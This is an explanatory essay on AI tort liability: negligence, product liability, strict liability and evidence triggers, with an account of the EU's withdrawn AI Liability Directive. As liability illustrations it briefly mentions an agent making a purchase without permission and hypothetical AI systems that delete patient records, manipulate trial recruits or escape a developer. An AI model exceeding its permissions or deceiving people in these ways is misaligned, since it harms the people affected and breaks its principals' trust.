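# Evidence triggers for moving AI liability from fault-based to strict as capabilities grow

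## What are fault-based and strict liability, and what is an evidence trigger?

Tort law is the set of rules for when an injured person can make someone else pay for the injury. Most of it uses fault-based liability, which lawyers call negligence, where the injured person receives compensation only if the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for harm it caused even if it took reasonable care. Courts and legislatures apply this exception to activities such as blasting and keeping wild animals.

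An evidence trigger is a legal rule that changes which kind of liability applies, or forces a decision on whether to change it, once someone establishes a specified fact. It appeals to legislators who do not know how dangerous AI will become, because they can leave developers under negligence for now and specify in advance what evidence would justify moving to a stricter rule (escalation).

In the United States, negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law, according to the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Courts have only begun to hear the first suits over chatbots, and much is unsettled, including whether an AI model counts as a product.

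### One accident under three rules

Suppose a hospital buys an AI agent to delete duplicate files. An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. One night the agent deletes several thousand patient records and their backups. The next morning a doctor sees no allergy note and gives penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it. The patient spends three weeks in intensive care, and the hospital pays a contractor to rebuild the records.

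The case is invented, but milder failures of the same sort have happened. In February 2025 OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, although OpenAI had built safeguards against such irreversible steps. Iskandar Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, takes the episode as a sign that agents can do harm even when their designers were not grossly careless.

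To sue the developer for **negligence**, the patient must prove that it owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty, and that the breach caused her injury. Breach is hard to prove because, as Haykel points out, the industry has no clear standards for building agents, so a court has little to measure the developer against. Her lawyers would look for a specific failure, such as a missing confirmation step before mass deletion.

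The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, thinks courts also frame the question of breach too narrowly. When a driver hits someone, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver needed so large a car. A court would likewise ask whether an AI developer ran the usual tests, and would ignore whether it should have released an agent it did not fully understand. Ramakrishnan disagrees, with some support in case law. In 2014 Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. If juries treat AI releases that way, a switch to strict liability would change less than its supporters expect.

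The patient must also show that the developer's carelessness caused her harm, not just that the agent deleted the allergy note. If the developer carelessly skipped a month of testing, she must show that the extra month would have exposed the fault or delayed the release. That may be hard with a model whose inner workings nobody can trace. Ramakrishnan expects judges to help, as they have before. In 1998 a federal appeals court let the finder of fact infer causation where a careless act had raised the odds of a particular kind of accident and that kind of accident then happened.

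The hospital's claim is weaker than the patient's. The hospital gave the agent permission to delete files, and its share of the blame counts against it. By Haykel's tally, a plaintiff who is even one percent at fault recovers nothing in four states and the District of Columbia, and 33 other states bar recovery once the plaintiff's share of fault reaches about half. Negligence law also protects against purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances, and deleted records may count as purely financial loss. The American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* project, which is drafting principles for courts, covers bodily injury and property damage, and a lost database doesn't fit easily into either category. Unlike the patient, the hospital may also be bound by a contract that limits its claim. Software companies routinely sell their products as-is and disclaim liability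 in the terms of service, as Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional notes.

**Product liability** is a producer's liability for harm from a defective product. The patient need not prove negligence, but she must show a defect. The Maine Legislature's *Liability* chapter, which is typical, makes a seller of dangerously defective goods liable even after taking "all possible care", and the victim needs no contract with the seller.

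She must first persuade the court that the agent is a product. A federal trial court in Florida treated a chatbot as a product in 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, but Ramakrishnan calls the general question unsettled. Product liability also applies only if someone has sold or distributed the product. If the agent had escaped from the developer's own offices before the developer sold or distributed it, and then wiped the hospital's servers, the patient would have to rely on a negligence claim.

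The next question is whether the product was defective, and here the word "strict" misleads many readers. A manufacturing defect is a flaw in one unit, such as a bottle with cracked glass, and the maker is liable however careful the factory was. A design defect runs through the whole product line. The deleting agent's flaw is almost certainly a design defect, because every customer received the same model. For several decades American courts could hold manufacturers strictly liable for bad designs too. In 1998 the American Law Institute, a private body whose "Restatements" of the law many judges follow, recommended a risk-utility test instead. Under that test the court weighs the dangers of the design against its usefulness and the cost of a safer alternative. A jury does much the same weighing when it decides whether a manufacturer was careful. Hyperdimensional printed a correction after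 describing design-defect liability as strict.

Some courts still ask whether the product was more dangerous than consumers would expect. Ramakrishnan considers this arguably the only truly strict form of design-defect liability, and adds that a court could very often reach the same result by inferring negligence from the accident itself. So a bill that offers "strict product liability" for AI may still require the patient to prove that the developer could reasonably have built a safer agent.

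**Strict liability** in the full sense requires neither carelessness nor a defect. Under the pattern jury instruction in the Illinois Courts' *Ultrahazardous Activities*, a person who carries on an ultrahazardous activity is liable for the injuries it proximately causes "regardless of the amount of care used". Under such a rule, the developer's test logs no longer determine liability, though they may still affect punitive damages. The patient must still prove that the deletion caused her injury, and the developer can contest that, for instance by arguing that the doctor never read allergy notes.

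### The rungs in between

Legislatures can adopt any of several rules between negligence and full strict liability. These rules can be roughly ordered by how strict they are.

| Rung | What changes in the hospital case |
|---|---|
| Disclosure duties | The developer must publish test results and report incidents. The patient still proves fault and causation, with better evidence. |
| Presumption of fault or causation | Once the patient proves a stated fact, such as a departure from industry practice, the court presumes carelessness, or the causal link, unless the developer rebuts it. |
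| Reversed burden of proof | The developer loses unless it proves that it took reasonable care. |
| Strict liability with a cap | The developer pays whether or not it was careful, up to a fixed sum. |
| Uncapped strict liability | The developer pays the whole loss. |
| Compulsory insurance | The developer must hold cover before it releases the agent. |

Haykel argues that published safety practices would give courts a way to measure reasonable care, which they now lack. Haykel would also let a plaintiff raise a presumption of liability by showing that the agent departed from best practice or from published, peer-reviewed reliability methods. The developer could rebut the presumption by proving that it complied or, where no standard existed, that it kept reasonable safeguards in place.

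Ramakrishnan proposes a milder rule for cases where a model has plainly malfunctioned. The jury could, but would not have to, find for the victim on the malfunction alone, without expert evidence of what the developer did wrong. A stronger version would require the jury to find for the victim unless the developer proved that it had taken care. Either rule would give the patient much of what she would get under strict liability, and Ramakrishnan presents them as reasons not to go further.

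Legislators can also make very small changes. California has barred defendants from arguing as a defense that the AI acted autonomously, but has left the rest of negligence law unchanged.

People's views on liability caps depend on what they think liability is for. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what American nuclear operators owe after an accident. Weil thinks such a cap makes sense only if the aim is to compensate victims. If the aim is to make companies prevent catastrophes, a cap undermines it, because companies can ignore any harm above the limit.

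Compulsory insurance is the last rung on the ladder, but it does not make the liability rule stricter. It addresses defendants who are judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages they owe. A developer with $200 million in assets that causes $2 billion of harm will leave nine-tenths of the loss unpaid under any rule, so it has little financial reason to guard against that part of the loss. Legislators can add an insurance requirement to any liability rule. They can also bypass liability rules and pay victims from a fund regardless of fault, as the United States does for vaccine injuries.

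Different kinds of AI can also be subject to different liability rules. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), argue that a single rule for all AI would usually be unworkable, and that negligence, product liability, strict liability and special statutes should each govern different uses and harms. On that view, a legislature might adopt a stricter rule for agents with access to hospital systems and keep the existing rule for homework tutors.

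### How courts escalate without a statute

Judges created most of American strict liability and can extend it case by case, mainly through the category of abnormally dangerous activities. Section 20 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, reproduced in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability* handout, sets two conditions for this category. The activity must create "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be "one of common usage".

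The handout applies the rule to a farmer who burns off straw across much of a 50-acre property. Even with every precaution, such fires escape about one time in ten and do substantial damage. That looks like the residual risk the Restatement's drafters had in mind, so the farmer's liability would depend on how common the practice is. Another example involves a plant that makes computer components "essential to the modern economy" and sometimes lets toxic fumes drift over its neighbors. The plant's usefulness does not weigh against liability, because the drafters dropped an older factor that counted an activity's value to the community in the defendant's favor.

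Both conditions are contested for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Weil argues that training such models is clearly not common usage, because it takes enormous computing resources, and that the real dispute is over how much risk remains after reasonable care. Ramakrishnan expects the common-usage condition to become a serious obstacle to strict liability as more companies, in more countries, learn to build models with dangerous capabilities. Ramakrishnan also notes that courts have generally refused to apply this kind of strict liability to sellers of dangerous things, as opposed to users. A judge in the hospital case might therefore decide that the hospital, not the developer, was carrying on the activity.

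Courts do change liability rules, though sometimes slowly. In *Dyer v. Maine Drilling & Blasting*, homeowners blamed a blasting company for damage to their house. The trial judge rejected their strict liability claim because of a 1950 Maine precedent (*Dyer v. Maine Drilling & Blasting, Inc*, 2009, Counsel Stack). In December 2009, Maine's highest court adopted strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, using the six-factor test from the older, second Restatement. It sent the case back because the parties still disputed whether the blasting had caused the damage (opinion reprinted by Open Casebook). Matthew Cobb (2010), in *The Wrong Approach at the Wrong Time?*, objected that the choice belonged to the legislature.

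Whoever was right about Maine, the episode shows the drawbacks of letting judges decide when to move to strict liability. They can act only when an injured person sues, their ruling binds one state, and the defendant learns of the stricter rule after the blasting is over. A legislature can set the rule in advance. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill by Alex Tsalidis (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, would have states treat frontier AI as an ultra-hazardous activity and hold frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harms. But legislators who vote for it must already believe that frontier AI is that dangerous.

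### The four parts of an evidence trigger

An evidence trigger suits legislators who are not yet sure whether to impose strict liability. It has four parts: a signal, a threshold, a decision-maker and a consequence. Here is a hypothetical clause for the hospital case: if the state health department confirms three incidents within twelve months in which AI agents destroyed patient records and someone was seriously injured, developers of such agents are strictly liable for injuries from any agent they release more than 90 days later.

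The signal is what officials watch, in this case confirmed incidents. It could also be training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), capability test results, the size of losses, or the price of insurance. The threshold is the level at which the rule changes, in this case three serious incidents in a year. A threshold that is too low produces a false trigger, where the law moves to the stricter rule when it isn't warranted, while one that is too high produces a missed trigger, where the law doesn't move when it should.

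The decision-maker in this clause is the health department, which confirms the facts but does not choose the consequence. The trigger is therefore automatic, meaning the law changes without a further political decision. The legislature could instead allow for judgment through designation, an official decision that a particular model, developer or event falls into the stricter category. The consequence here is strict liability for later releases, but it could be any rung of the ladder, or just a requirement that the legislature vote.

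Review clauses and sunset clauses are more familiar ways for legislators to hedge against uncertainty. A review clause requires an authority to reassess a law by a set date, but does not change the law. A sunset clause ends all or part of a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Even widespread harm in the first year would not bring either date forward.

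## Should liability become stricter as AI systems become more capable?

The economic case for strict liability depends on the difference between how carefully people do something dangerous and how much of it they do. Steven Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, used driving as an example. Under negligence, a driver who always takes due care doesn't pay for any pedestrians they still injure. The driver has no financial reason to consider those injuries when deciding how far to drive, and may set out "on a mere whim". Under strict liability, the driver pays after every accident, so each extra mile adds to what they can expect to pay. Businesses would pass this expected cost on to customers. If taxi drivers had to pay for every pedestrian they injured, fares would rise and people would take fewer taxis.

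Courts could in theory judge how much people drive as well as how carefully. Shavell thinks they avoid this because they are poorly placed to decide how many miles a person ought to drive, or how much an industry ought to produce. People will also neglect any other precaution that courts leave out of the standard of care, including research into safer technology. Leaving out such research could matter a great deal in AI, where some of the precautions a developer needs don't exist yet. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) gives a simpler example of a neglected precaution, in which a construction firm keeps an old crane because it knows a victim would struggle to prove the need for a newer one.

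For an AI developer, the level of activity includes whether to release a model at all. Weil expects courts not to review that decision, while Ramakrishnan expects that they will.

### A release worth $5 million

Suppose a developer will earn $5 million from releasing a model, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident remains even though it has taken due care. If the accident would cause $1 billion of harm, the expected loss is $1 million, and the release leaves society $4 million better off. If it would cause $20 billion of harm, the expected loss is $20 million, and the release leaves society $15 million worse off.

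Under negligence, the developer releases the model in both cases, because it took due care and will owe nothing. Under strict liability, it releases the model only in the first case. A judge doesn't have to work out whether the release was worthwhile, because strict liability gives the developer a reason to work that out itself.

But if a jury can find the release itself careless, the developer in the second case faces the same $20 million expected bill under negligence and would also hold back the release. The two rules differ only to the extent that courts fail to ask whether the release was reasonable, or get the answer wrong.

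Now suppose the $20 billion model would also bring $30 million of benefit to people who pay the developer nothing for it. Releasing it would then give society an expected net gain of $15 million. Strict liability would still deter the release, because the developer would expect to pay $20 million in damages and gain only $5 million, one-seventh of the total benefit.

The developer's wealth matters as well. A company with $2 billion in assets can't lose more than that, so its expected bill is $2 million, and it will go ahead with a harmful release even under strict liability. Strict liability deters that release only if the developer has more than $5 billion to lose. This is a problem for the argument that liability should become stricter as the possible harms grow, because the stricter rule achieves less the further those harms exceed the company's assets.

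| Case | Society's expected gain | Under negligence | Under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion harm | +$4 million | Releases | Releases |
| $20 billion harm | −$15 million | Releases | Holds back |
| $20 billion harm, $30 million benefit to others | +$15 million | Releases | Holds back |
| $20 billion harm, developer has $2 billion | −$15 million | Releases | Releases |

The negligence column assumes that courts do not question the release itself. The first three rows assume that the developer can pay in full.

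### Weil's case for strict liability and punitive damages

Weil argues that a developer can follow best practice and still leave the public in serious danger, because nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe. If a model could help someone shut down a city's power grid, the responsible choice may be to withhold it until safeguards improve. Developers understand their models better than regulators do, so Weil would make them pay for any harm and let them decide when a release is worth the risk.

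Critics reply that this would slow innovation. Weil answers that strict liability costs developers little while the expected harm is small, and deters them only when the expected harm rivals the benefits. The first row of the table fits that claim, since the stricter rule changes nothing there. If Weil is right, the burden of strict liability grows automatically as models become more dangerous, so a legislature can adopt it now without a trigger. An evidence trigger makes sense only if strict liability does real damage while AI is still fairly safe.

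For harms too large for anyone to pay for, Weil adds punitive damages, awarded after near misses. For example, an AI system running a drug trial might fail to recruit enough people honestly and manipulate them into joining. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries, and Weil would have the court add a sum for the much larger catastrophe that a similarly deceptive but more patient system might have caused.

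The method works only if near misses are common. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, punitive damages can account for harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount, but with ten they reach only ten times that amount. If the developer and its insurers could pay at most $2 billion, courts would need about ten near misses for every $20 billion catastrophe. In an online discussion, Weil also conceded that developers might learn to eliminate the near misses without doing much to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Weil proposes making the award depend heavily on how closely the two risks are correlated, which a court would find hard to measure.

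Weil, who supports strict liability from the start, also proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, a talk at Harvard, that insurance requirements grow with a model's dangerous capabilities.

### Ramakrishnan's defense of negligence

Ramakrishnan's main objection is that strict liability makes developers pay for all the harm they cause without letting them collect all the good they do, as in the third row of the table. The problem is worse for general-purpose models because they produce benefits in so many fields. It also affects much smaller decisions than whether to release a model, such as how freely a chatbot answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses the answer for self-harm, it will make the chatbot refuse far too often. It might also leave the consumer market and sell only to businesses, whose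 employees are less likely to turn to a chatbot in a mental health crisis.

In an 1880 case about a dangerous machine, an English judge said that if the owner's profits won't cover the damage, the machine "ought to be suppressed", but Ramakrishnan argues that liability has probably driven some socially valuable vaccines off the market. Shavell would keep strict liability and subsidize activities that benefit others, and Weil (2024) takes the same position in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. In the example, a subsidy of a little over $15 million would make the blocked release worthwhile for the developer.

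Ramakrishnan argues that a general subsidy would not change a developer's reasons for caution about particular answers. Even a heavily subsidized company would want its model to refuse to write code that a few users might abuse. To change that, the government would have to pay for particular capabilities in particular circumstances, and Ramakrishnan doubts that any legislature will set up such a scheme. This doubt seems right for millions of everyday answers, but it is less convincing for a single decision about whether to release a very dangerous model, because officials could look at the benefits of that release.

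Strict liability raises a similar difficulty when someone else misuses or carelessly modifies a model. Suppose a novice learns enough programming from a model to break into a crypto wallet and steal the funds, or a university carelessly trains a model further for medical diagnosis and a patient is harmed as a result. Ramakrishnan thinks virtually no court would make the original developer pay in either case just for supplying the model, but a general rule of strict liability would require it.

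Supporters can instead limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone can draw the boundary. Even if a model that attacks power grids by itself qualifies, a court would still have to decide whether one that finds flaws in sophisticated code does, or one that finds flaws in simple code. It would have to weigh the risk each ability adds against the reasons for releasing it, as it does in a negligence case. And once many models can carry out cyberattacks, releasing another may help defenders more than attackers. On this argument, the case for strict liability weakens as dangerous capabilities spread.

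Ramakrishnan also rejects the claim that negligence can't cover the decision to release a model. Releasing a model despite a substantial remaining risk is careless in the ordinary sense of the word. In 1951 the British judge Lord Reid said that if people couldn't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play there. Ramakrishnan searched for an AI developer that had defended a lawsuit by arguing that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's behavior, and found none. The developers all argued that they had taken reasonable precautions. This is modest evidence because the early suits mostly concern chatbots and suicide, and a jury may find it easier to condemn the release of a chatbot that encourages a teenager to die than the release of a model that carried a 1 in 1,000 risk of disaster.

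Ramakrishnan argues that negligence can deter better than strict liability when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause. Suppose a developer with $5 billion in assets has a model that might do $200 billion of harm. The developer can cut the chance of disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent for $10 million, to 0.5 percent for $50 million, or to 0.1 percent for $200 million. Society would want the most expensive program. Under strict liability, the developer would prefer the cheapest, which costs it $60 million including $50 million in expected liability, while the middle program costs $75 million including $25 million in expected liability. Under negligence, the developer can avoid liability by taking enough care, so it would choose the $50 million program if courts accepted that as sufficient.

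This advantage has a limit that Ramakrishnan's discussion omits. If courts required the $200 million program, the developer would do better to buy the cheapest program and risk bankruptcy, at a total expected cost of $60 million. On these figures, negligence liability can induce the developer to buy the middle program but not the one society needs.

Ramakrishnan would still change the negligence standard. The proposed rule would let a jury find for the victim based on a plain malfunction alone. Courts might count as a malfunction any conduct that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, or that violates a clear safety expectation. Such behavior is strong evidence that the developer was careless, so the rule would do little to discourage useful releases. It would also help victims who can't find an expert witness, since many of the people who understand these models have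 worked for the companies that make them. Ramakrishnan is even open to strict product liability for this narrow group of failures. But Ramakrishnan argues that no liability rule is enough, partly because the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from looking for risks, and that governments will also need to regulate developers before harm occurs.

### When can a company sensibly insure everyone else?

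The law professor Kyle Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, offers a test based on the kind of harm rather than on how advanced the system is. Enterprise liability would make manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries arising from the use of their AI systems, regardless of fault. Logue would impose it where three conditions hold:

- The company can prevent the harm more cheaply than anyone else who would respond to the incentive.
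- Consumers won't respond to the risk. They misjudge it, and their health and disability insurers don't charge them more for using risky AI products.
- The remaining risk consists of separate accidents that an insurer can spread across many customers, so the company can reasonably include the cover in its price.

In Logue's view, self-driving cars and medical AI meet these conditions, and a federal scheme modeled on workers' compensation could pay the victims. Financial advice fails the third condition because a market fall affects everyone at once, and no company can insure against losses like that.

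Logue's third condition is a problem for making liability stricter as capabilities grow. A flaw in a widely used model exists in every copy, and a single engineered pathogen could injure people in many countries, so many people could suffer losses at once. If greater capability makes losses larger and more likely to occur together, it strengthens the case for preventing them but weakens the case for making the developer insure everyone against them.

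### Does more capable mean more dangerous?

Expected loss is the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm it would do, and the two can move in opposite directions as models become more capable. Arguments for escalation usually rest on the assumption that a more capable model is more dangerous, which may not hold if it is also more reliable. Suppose a new model could do $20 billion of harm, twenty times as much as its predecessor, but greater reliability cuts the chance of an accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 40,000. The expected loss drops from $1 million to $500,000. A trigger based only on capability would tighten the law even though the expected loss had halved. That would be a false trigger unless the legislature had a separate reason to worry about very large losses.

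Victims of a $20 billion accident are less likely to be paid in full than victims of a $1 billion accident, however rare the accident is. Greater reliability does nothing to prevent deliberate misuse, since a model that follows instructions more dependably is also more useful to criminals. The choice of liability rule should depend on how much risk remains after reasonable care, and capability is only a rough guide to that.

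### Aircraft went from strict liability to negligence

A legislature could also start with strict liability and move to fault-based liability later. When a technology is new, courts don't know what a careful operator does, so they can't apply negligence well. Strict liability doesn't require them to decide whether an operator was careful. After some years of experience, courts can say what reasonable care requires, and the legislature can then adopt a negligence standard.

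In 1922, an American commission proposed a uniform law that made aircraft owners strictly liable for harm to people and property on the ground, and 23 states adopted it. The American Law Institute explained in 1938 that even a well-built and well-flown airplane might crash. But according to the Washington Supreme Court's *Crosby v. Cox Aircraft Company* (1987), only 18 states still held owners strictly liable by 1945, and only six by 1987.

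That case began when a plane ran out of fuel on its way back to Seattle and landed on the roof of Douglas Crosby's garage, doing $3,199.89 of damage. The majority decided that Crosby had to prove negligence. The judges accepted that a crash could still do great harm, but thought that regulation and better engineering had made crashes rare and let careful operators reduce the overall risk enough that strict liability was unnecessary.

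Justice Brachtenbach dissented. Crosby had taken no part in the flight and gained nothing from it, yet now had to investigate an aircraft's fuel system to recover about $3,200. The defendants had also expanded the case to include a parts maker and six other property owners. Brachtenbach compared the majority's citing of safety statistics to telling a widow that her husband should, statistically, have lived another 20 years. The same objection applies to a bystander injured by an AI system, even if safety figures improve.

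The history of aviation law also fits the theory imperfectly. Hearne (1931) surveys early state laws in *The Liability of an Aviator for Damage to Persons and Property* and lists Arizona and Connecticut as making negligence the rule in 1929, when aviation was still young. By 1965 the American Law Institute had narrowed strict liability to flights that were hazardous in themselves, such as tests of experimental aircraft, as a New York court noted in *Crist v. Civil Air Patrol*. In 1977 the Institute again recommended strict liability for all ground damage. The Washington judges found no case that had relied on this recommendation and refused to make an exception even for test flights.

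They also counted it in aviation's favor that flying had become common. Shavell considers that a bad reason, because an activity dangerous enough to justify strict liability when one person does it is no less dangerous when thousands do. He found no other country that limits strict liability to uncommon activities, and he traces the American limit to the advisers who drafted the 1938 Restatement. On this view, a legislature should relax AI liability when the risk that remains after due care has fallen, not simply because AI has become common.

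Even then, aviation may be a poor guide to when courts should move from strict liability to negligence for AI. The Washington court relied on extensive federal rules for designing, testing and certifying aircraft. AI developers in the United States face no comparable system, so a court that followed the aviation example would lack much of the evidence that reassured the Washington judges.

### Waiting for evidence or acting at once

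A legislature that doesn't know which row of the table it is in can keep negligence and wait for evidence, or impose strict liability immediately, as the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes for catastrophes. Waiting is valuable because legislators may learn how large the benefits to others are, and courts may learn what careful development looks like. If strict liability keeps useful models off the market, it also prevents people from learning from their use. Legal scholar Kevin Frazier, to whom Weil's *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) responds, thinks it is premature to rely even on existing tort law while norms for AI are still forming.

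But some harms leave no chance to correct the mistake. Strict liability normally protects customers who underestimate a risk, because the seller must compensate them and includes the cost in the price. Shavell noted in 1980 that this protection fails where money can't compensate for the loss, as with death. In the last row of the table, a company with $2 billion leaves victims at least $18 billion short. A developer that holds back a model can still release it next year, but the delay can also cause irreversible harm if the model would have diagnosed diseases that doctors missed.

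It also takes a long time to learn from experience how likely a rare disaster is. If each release carries an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, there is a 90 percent chance that 100 releases will pass without one, and a 37 percent chance that 1,000 will. Several years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence about whether the risk was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, and legislators who waited for an accident would often learn of the danger only when a catastrophe happened. If they are going to wait, they need evidence that can appear earlier, such as near misses or test results.

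Legislatures can also make waiting less risky by saying in advance which rule will apply. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) proposes that they credibly announce strict liability and punitive damages before the first case that might call for them. A published trigger could have some of the same effect, since a developer planning a model two years ahead would have to consider which rule would apply at release. Judges are unlikely to provide that warning. In *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts probably won't impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if the courts see AI as socially useful.

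Waiting for evidence before adopting strict liability does the least harm where accidents are frequent enough to reveal the risk quickly and small enough for developers to pay for. It does the most harm where accidents are rare and catastrophic, but adopting strict liability today would do little to prevent those unless the legislature added compulsory insurance, punitive damages for near misses, or direct regulation.

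## What became of the EU's plan to review the case for strict AI liability?

Between 2020 and 2025 the European Union worked on a law that would have kept AI liability fault-based at first and required a review of strict liability some years later. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafted the law. To take effect, it needed approval from both the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit. It never got that approval, and the Commission withdrew it.

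### Parliament's request in 2020

The process began with a stricter proposal. On 20 October 2020, the European Parliament voted 626 to 25, with 40 abstentions, to adopt *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, a resolution asking the Commission to make operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable for harm.

An operator was anyone who controlled the risk of a system in use and benefited from it, much like the owner of a car. The term also covered a company that continuously supplied the system's data and technical support, unless product liability law already applied to that company. In the case of the agent that deleted patient records, the hospital would have been one operator and the developer might have been another. If both were operators, the patient could have claimed her whole loss from either, and the two would then have shared the compensation according to how much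 control each had.

Strict liability would have applied only to systems on a list. A system belonged on it if, acting autonomously, it had significant potential to harm people in a way that was random and went beyond what anyone could reasonably expect. The Commission would have reviewed the list at least every six months and amended it by delegated act, which doesn't require a new law. Members also wanted the Commission to assess a system's risk during its product safety check, so that no high-risk system could reach the market before the insurance requirement applied to it. Operators of unlisted systems would have remained liable only for fault, but would have had to prove they were not at fault.

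The draft regulation attached to the resolution capped damages at €2 million for death or injury, and at €1 million for damaged property or for significant immaterial harm that led to a financial loss. Everyone hurt in the same incident would have shared these sums, so an operator whose system killed 100 people would have paid at most €2 million under this rule, or €20,000 per death. The plan suited collisions with drones and delivery robots, but it gave operators little extra reason to prevent a catastrophe.

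Parliament had in effect proposed a designation process in which officials would have to consider twice a year whether new systems belonged on the list. Adding a system would have changed the liability rule for its operators. The criteria contained no numbers, which left the Commission a good deal of discretion.

### Three options and a tie

The European Commission responded on 28 September 2022 with its *AI Liability Directive* (2022). A directive is an EU law that each member state must write into its national law. The Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) had compared three options, and one of its case studies helps explain how they differ. In it, a street-cleaning robot drives into a baby stroller parked in front of an advertising banner with a similar pattern, slightly injuring the baby. The report lists seven possible causes, including a flawed vision system, a missed software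 update, a careless remote supervisor and a hacker.

**Option 1** would have kept fault-based liability and made fault easier to prove. A court could order companies to disclose a high-risk system's safety records, and if the defendant refused, the court would presume that it had breached its duty of care. Suppose the family proved that the cleaning company had ignored the instructions for supervising its robots. If that failure was reasonably likely to have influenced the robot's behavior, the court would presume that it had unless the company proved otherwise, so the family would not have to explain how the software mistook a stroller for a banner.

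**Option 2** would have added strict liability for professional operators of certain highly autonomous systems. If the robot was on the list of covered systems, the family would only have to show that it hit the stroller. The list would include systems that could frequently or severely harm members of the public who had not chosen the risk. Autonomous drones and vehicles might qualify, but a stationary robot in an enclosed space probably would not. The Commission could also have required operators to buy insurance. The insurer would pay the victim, then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault or from the maker of a defective robot.

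Option 3 would have introduced Option 1 immediately and scheduled a review of whether to add the rest of Option 2. The Commission called this a staged approach.

Staff scored each option from −5 to +5 on six criteria, compared with doing nothing.

| Criterion | Option 1: easier proof | Option 2: strict liability now | Option 3: staged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal certainty | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Preventing different national rules | 4 | 4 | 4 |
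| Protecting victims and building trust | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Efficiency | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Coherence with other law | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Proportionality | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| **Total** | **24** | **21** | **24** |

Option 2 lost a point for legal certainty because most of the systems that might deserve strict liability were not yet on the market, so the Commission could not describe them precisely enough for companies to know whether the rule covered them. It lost a point for proportionality because nobody knew whether victims would still go uncompensated once proof became easier. It lost a third point, for coherence, because a machine with AI might have been subject to strict liability in a country where a machine doing the same job without AI was not. Insurers also said they had too little accident data to price the risk.

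The expected cost was not the main obstacle. Staff gave all three options the same score for efficiency. They estimated that Option 1 would add between €5.35 million and €16.1 million a year to liability insurance premiums across the EU, and that strict liability with compulsory insurance would add between €12.44 million and €37.57 million. Even the highest figure is less than 0.1% of the €42 billion Europeans paid for liability insurance each year. These estimates rest on early forecasts of the AI market and are a poor guide to the cost today.

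The expected benefit to victims was also modest. Staff assumed that a victim of an AI accident spends about €4,150 more on technical experts than a victim of an ordinary accident. Option 1 would save about €2,000 of that and strict liability about €2,500. The comparison leaves out people who never sue because they expect to lose, and strict liability might help them most.

Options 1 and 3 did not tie in an earlier draft of the impact assessment. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, read that draft and objected that the two options were the same in substance, since the Commission could review either law once it had more evidence. The Board told staff to score them equally "at the minimum" and to reconsider whether Option 3 had any practical relevance.

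Staff equalized the scores and kept Option 3 as their choice. They argued that this review, unlike a normal evaluation of whether a law has worked, would collect evidence for a specific future decision. Their other reasons were political. By mentioning strict liability in the text, the Commission could show Parliament that it had taken up both parts of the 2020 request. It could also satisfy the citizens who had answered its public consultation, since 77 percent of them (68 of 88) wanted uniform EU rules on strict liability. Businesses could accept the proposal more easily because it would not impose strict liability yet. Seventy percent of them (59 of 84) opposed EU rules on strict liability that member states could make stricter, though only 42 percent opposed uniform rules.

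The memorandum that accompanied the proposal did not mention the tie. It told legislators that the analysis had ranked Option 3 highest.

### What Article 5 would have required

Article 5 of the proposal set out the second stage. Within five years of the deadline for national transposition, the Commission would have had to review the directive and send a report to Parliament, the Council and an advisory committee, "accompanied, where appropriate, by a legislative proposal". It would have had to evaluate whether no-fault liability was appropriate for operators of certain AI systems and whether those operators needed insurance, taking into account the effect on the spread of AI, especially among small companies.

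Parliament had asked for a decision every six months, but the review would have been due seven years after the AI Liability Directive took effect, including two years for member states to transpose it. If the directive had taken effect at the start of 2025, the report would have been due at the start of 2032. Strict liability would then have needed a separate law. The Commission proposed the new Product Liability Directive on the same day as the AI Liability Directive, and its rules apply a little over four years after that proposal. At that pace, strict liability for AI operators would have arrived in about 2036.

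The directive did include a serious plan for collecting evidence. National governments would have sent data to the Commission every year, starting at the end of the second full year after transposition. The Commission expected to learn how victims fared in court and in settlements, and to use the incident reports that companies file under the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. It would also have drawn on its own studies of product safety and self-driving cars. From this evidence it planned to assess four matters:

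- how widely companies had introduced highly autonomous and opaque AI systems
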